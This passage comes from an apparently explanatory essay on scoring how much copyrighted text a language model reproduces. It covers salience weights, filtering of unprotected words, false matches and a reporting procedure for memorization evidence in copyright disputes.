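probability that reviewers choose line i over line j = v_i / (v_i + v_j)

If reviewers choose the hook over an ordinary line 80% of the time, its value is four times that of an ordinary line. With 24 ordinary lines worth 1 each, its weight is 4/28, or 0.14. If they choose it 90% of the time, its value is 9 and its weight is 9/33, or 0.27. Output B overtakes output A when the hook's value reaches 5, meaning reviewers prefer the hook five times out of six. A panel can measure that preference rate directly, but it can't observe the corresponding weight of 0.17.

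The method assumes that a line with four times the odds of winning a comparison is four times as important, though the reviewers never say so. It also fails when reviewers are unanimous. If everyone always chose the hook, its value would be infinite and the verses would have no weight. Adding a few artificial split votes to every comparison prevents this.

### How the score can mislead

A famous line may not be original, so before scoring, the evaluator has to set the weights of unprotected words to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1. If the hook turned out to be an old proverb, output B's score would fall from 40% to zero and output A's would rise to 20.8%. Haviv and colleagues mention a similar problem in images. Getty claimed that Stable Diffusion tends to reproduce its watermark. Viewers would recognize the watermark immediately, but Haviv and colleagues regard it as a functional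 feature that copyright does not protect.

Rescaling can also exaggerate the extent of copying. If a 500-word news report contained only one original sentence, an output that copied that sentence would score 100%. The evaluator should therefore report how much of the source remained after filtering.

**Quoted lines are also the most duplicated in training data.** This is a problem for weights based on quotations, because the same quotations can both raise a line's weight and cause the model to memorize it. A few copies may be enough for this. *Hubble* (2025) inserted one of two paraphrases of a sentence into a model's training data and tested which one the model assigned higher probability. The inserted version began to receive higher probability after as few as four copies. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) reports that models are also more likely to memorize a rare sequence as the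 number of copies rises.

Suppose 1% of a novel's words are famous and account for 40% of its salience score. A model trained only on reviews of the novel could learn those words and score 40%, much as Phi 4 could reproduce the famous quotations in Coates's book.

Rare words complicate weights based on surprisal too. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorization as the number of bits a trained model saves in encoding a text, beyond what a reference model saves. By this measure, models memorize a text more when it contains more rare words. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* reports that rare sequences are more likely to be memorized if they contain no rare tokens. The difference may come from the measures, since a rare word leaves more bits to save but is also another word the model can get wrong, which would prevent an exact match. Either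 way, an evaluator can't assume that a model is equally likely to copy high-weight and low-weight words.

A party can choose the weights that suit it. The table applies five sources of weights to the same lyric, using invented but plausible findings.

| Source of weights | Finding about the hook | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | Its words average 9 bits, the others 5 | 19.4% | 7.0% |
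| Place in the song | A rule counts its words three times | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Choices between lines | Reviewers prefer it nine times in ten | 15.2% | 27.3% |
| Readers' highlights | 40 of 50 readers mark it; 4 of 50 mark each other word | 14.7% | 29.4% |
| Quotations online | 70% of the words people quote come from it | 6.3% | 70.0% |

A defendant accused over output B could argue for weighting by surprisal because it is objective, while the claimant could argue for quotation counts because they reflect the public's judgment. The two scores would differ by a factor of ten. The evaluator should fix the weights in advance and also publish the scores under each of the other sources of weights.

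Copying a long passage can infringe even if readers consider the passage unimportant. If a model reproduced a 10,000-word subplot from a 100,000-word novel and readers gave that subplot 2% of the weight, the salience score would be 2%. Few judges would call 10,000 copied words trivial, and the copy might replace part of the market for the book. A salience score can show that a short passage is important, but a low score doesn't excuse copying a long one.

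**Salience weights magnify false matches.** A chance match of eight words adds 4 percentage points to the score under equal weights, but 40 under salience weights if it falls on the hook. This strengthens Cooper's objection to adding up short matches that do not individually rule out coincidence, so every match in a high-weight position should pass its own test for coincidence.

Titles are especially likely to inflate the score because they often appear in hooks and evaluators often put them in the prompt. If the title supplied three of the hook's eight words and each word had a weight of 0.05, only the other five would count, and the score would fall from 40% to 25%. The chance test for the remaining words also has to count the title as part of the prompt.

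### A reporting procedure

An evaluator should report the strength of the evidence of copying, the protected share of the passage and its importance as three separate figures, alongside its length. Multiplying the three would hide which of them made the score low. Suppose an analyst is 95% confident that a model copied each of two passages. The first is 10% protected and has an importance score of 0.80, and the second is fully protected but scores 0.08. Both products are 0.076. A defendant would argue that the first passage was mostly common property and that the second was too minor to matter, and these defences need different evidence.

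The work should proceed in this order:

1. Choose one version of the source, mark its repeated passages and fix the weights.
2. Generate the outputs, recording the prompts, settings and number of attempts.
3. Find the matches, remove the words that the prompt supplied, and run the same test on a model or a text that provides a negative control.
4. Remove the unprotected words, rescale the weights and calculate the scores.
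5. Recalculate the scores with the other sources of weights and with different groups of reviewers.

The following report on the two outputs is invented. It uses the panel that prefers the hook nine times in ten and assumes that one of the five eight-word lines in output A turned out to be a stock saying.

| Figure | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 40 words, 20% of the lyric | 8 words, 4% of the lyric |
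| Evidence of copying | In 3 of 100 attempts | In 12 of 100 attempts |
| Negative control | In 0 of 1,000 attempts | In 0 of 1,000 attempts |
| Protected share of the copied words | 80% | 100% |
| Importance, using the panel's weights | 12.5% | 28% |
| Importance, using the other four sources | 5% to 16% | 7% to 71% |

The control attempts come from a model that has never seen the song. None of the 1,000 attempts produced a false alarm, but the true false-alarm rate could still be above zero. If n independent attempts produce no false alarms, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Here that bound is 0.3%, far below the 12% for output B.

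Filtering out the stock saying also lowers the hook weight at which B overtakes A from 0.17 to 0.15, so the evaluator should recalculate this threshold after any filtering.

When the evaluator has access to the model's probabilities, the evidence can be more detailed. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues report by how much a passage exceeds the threshold they set from unseen text:

margin = log10 (the passage's score / the threshold)

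For *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B, the threshold is a probability of 10^−21. A passage with a probability of 10^−3 would be 10^18 times as probable as the threshold, giving it a margin of 18. The same paper also plots *The Hunger Games* as a strip in which the colour at each position shows the strongest evidence of memorization there. A second strip showing the salience weights would let a reader see whether the model memorized the parts that matter.

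The evaluator should report the reviewers' chance-corrected agreement and how much the importance score depends on who was on the panel. A standard way to measure this dependence is to draw a new panel of the same size at random from the original reviewers, allowing repeats, recalculate the score, and repeat the process 1,000 times. The range containing the middle 95% of the results shows the uncertainty. If B's range ran from 12% to 45%, the panel would be too small to say whether B's importance was above or below A's.

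The evaluator should also publish the length of every match behind each score. Cooper complains that the book-copying study left these lengths out, so readers can't tell how much of a coverage figure comes from runs of only five or six words. The evaluator should also report the best single output separately from the pooled result. Together, outputs A and B cover 24% of the lyric by length and, before filtering, 52.5% by salience with the original weight of 0.40, but no user saw both in one answer.

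### Specificity, substantiality and accessibility

*Exploring an Agenda on Memorization-based Copyright Verification* (2025) proposes that researchers design memorization evidence around three objectives: specificity, substantiality and accessibility. It addresses copyright owners who suspect that a developer trained on their work but cannot see the training data. In the United States, these owners need enough evidence to get a lawsuit past its opening stage and into discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents.

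The three figures fit these objectives fairly well. Evidence of copying bears on specificity, if that means whether the output points to one work rather than many. Length and importance both bear on substantiality. An evaluator needs to report both, because the Court in *Harper & Row* treated importance as decisive about the amount taken, and a score for importance alone would excuse copying the 10,000-word subplot.

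The protected share does not clearly fit under any of the three. An evaluator who counted it as part of specificity would give Rural's planted telephone listings a high score.

The importance score leaves out accessibility, which could include both how easily users can obtain the copied text and how easily a rightsholder can test for it. The evaluator should therefore also report the number of attempts, the cost, and what the prompts already contained. Haviv and colleagues ask researchers to report any prior knowledge they used, such as access to the training data or the work itself. Cooper treats cost as part of whether extraction is practical, and therefore whether the extracted text could replace the original.

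The figures also matter at different stages. A rightsholder trying to reach discovery mainly needs specific evidence of training, and a fragment of little importance, such as the producer's spoken tag in the Suno output, can provide it. In a claim that the output infringes, the protected share and the importance of the copied passage matter much more.
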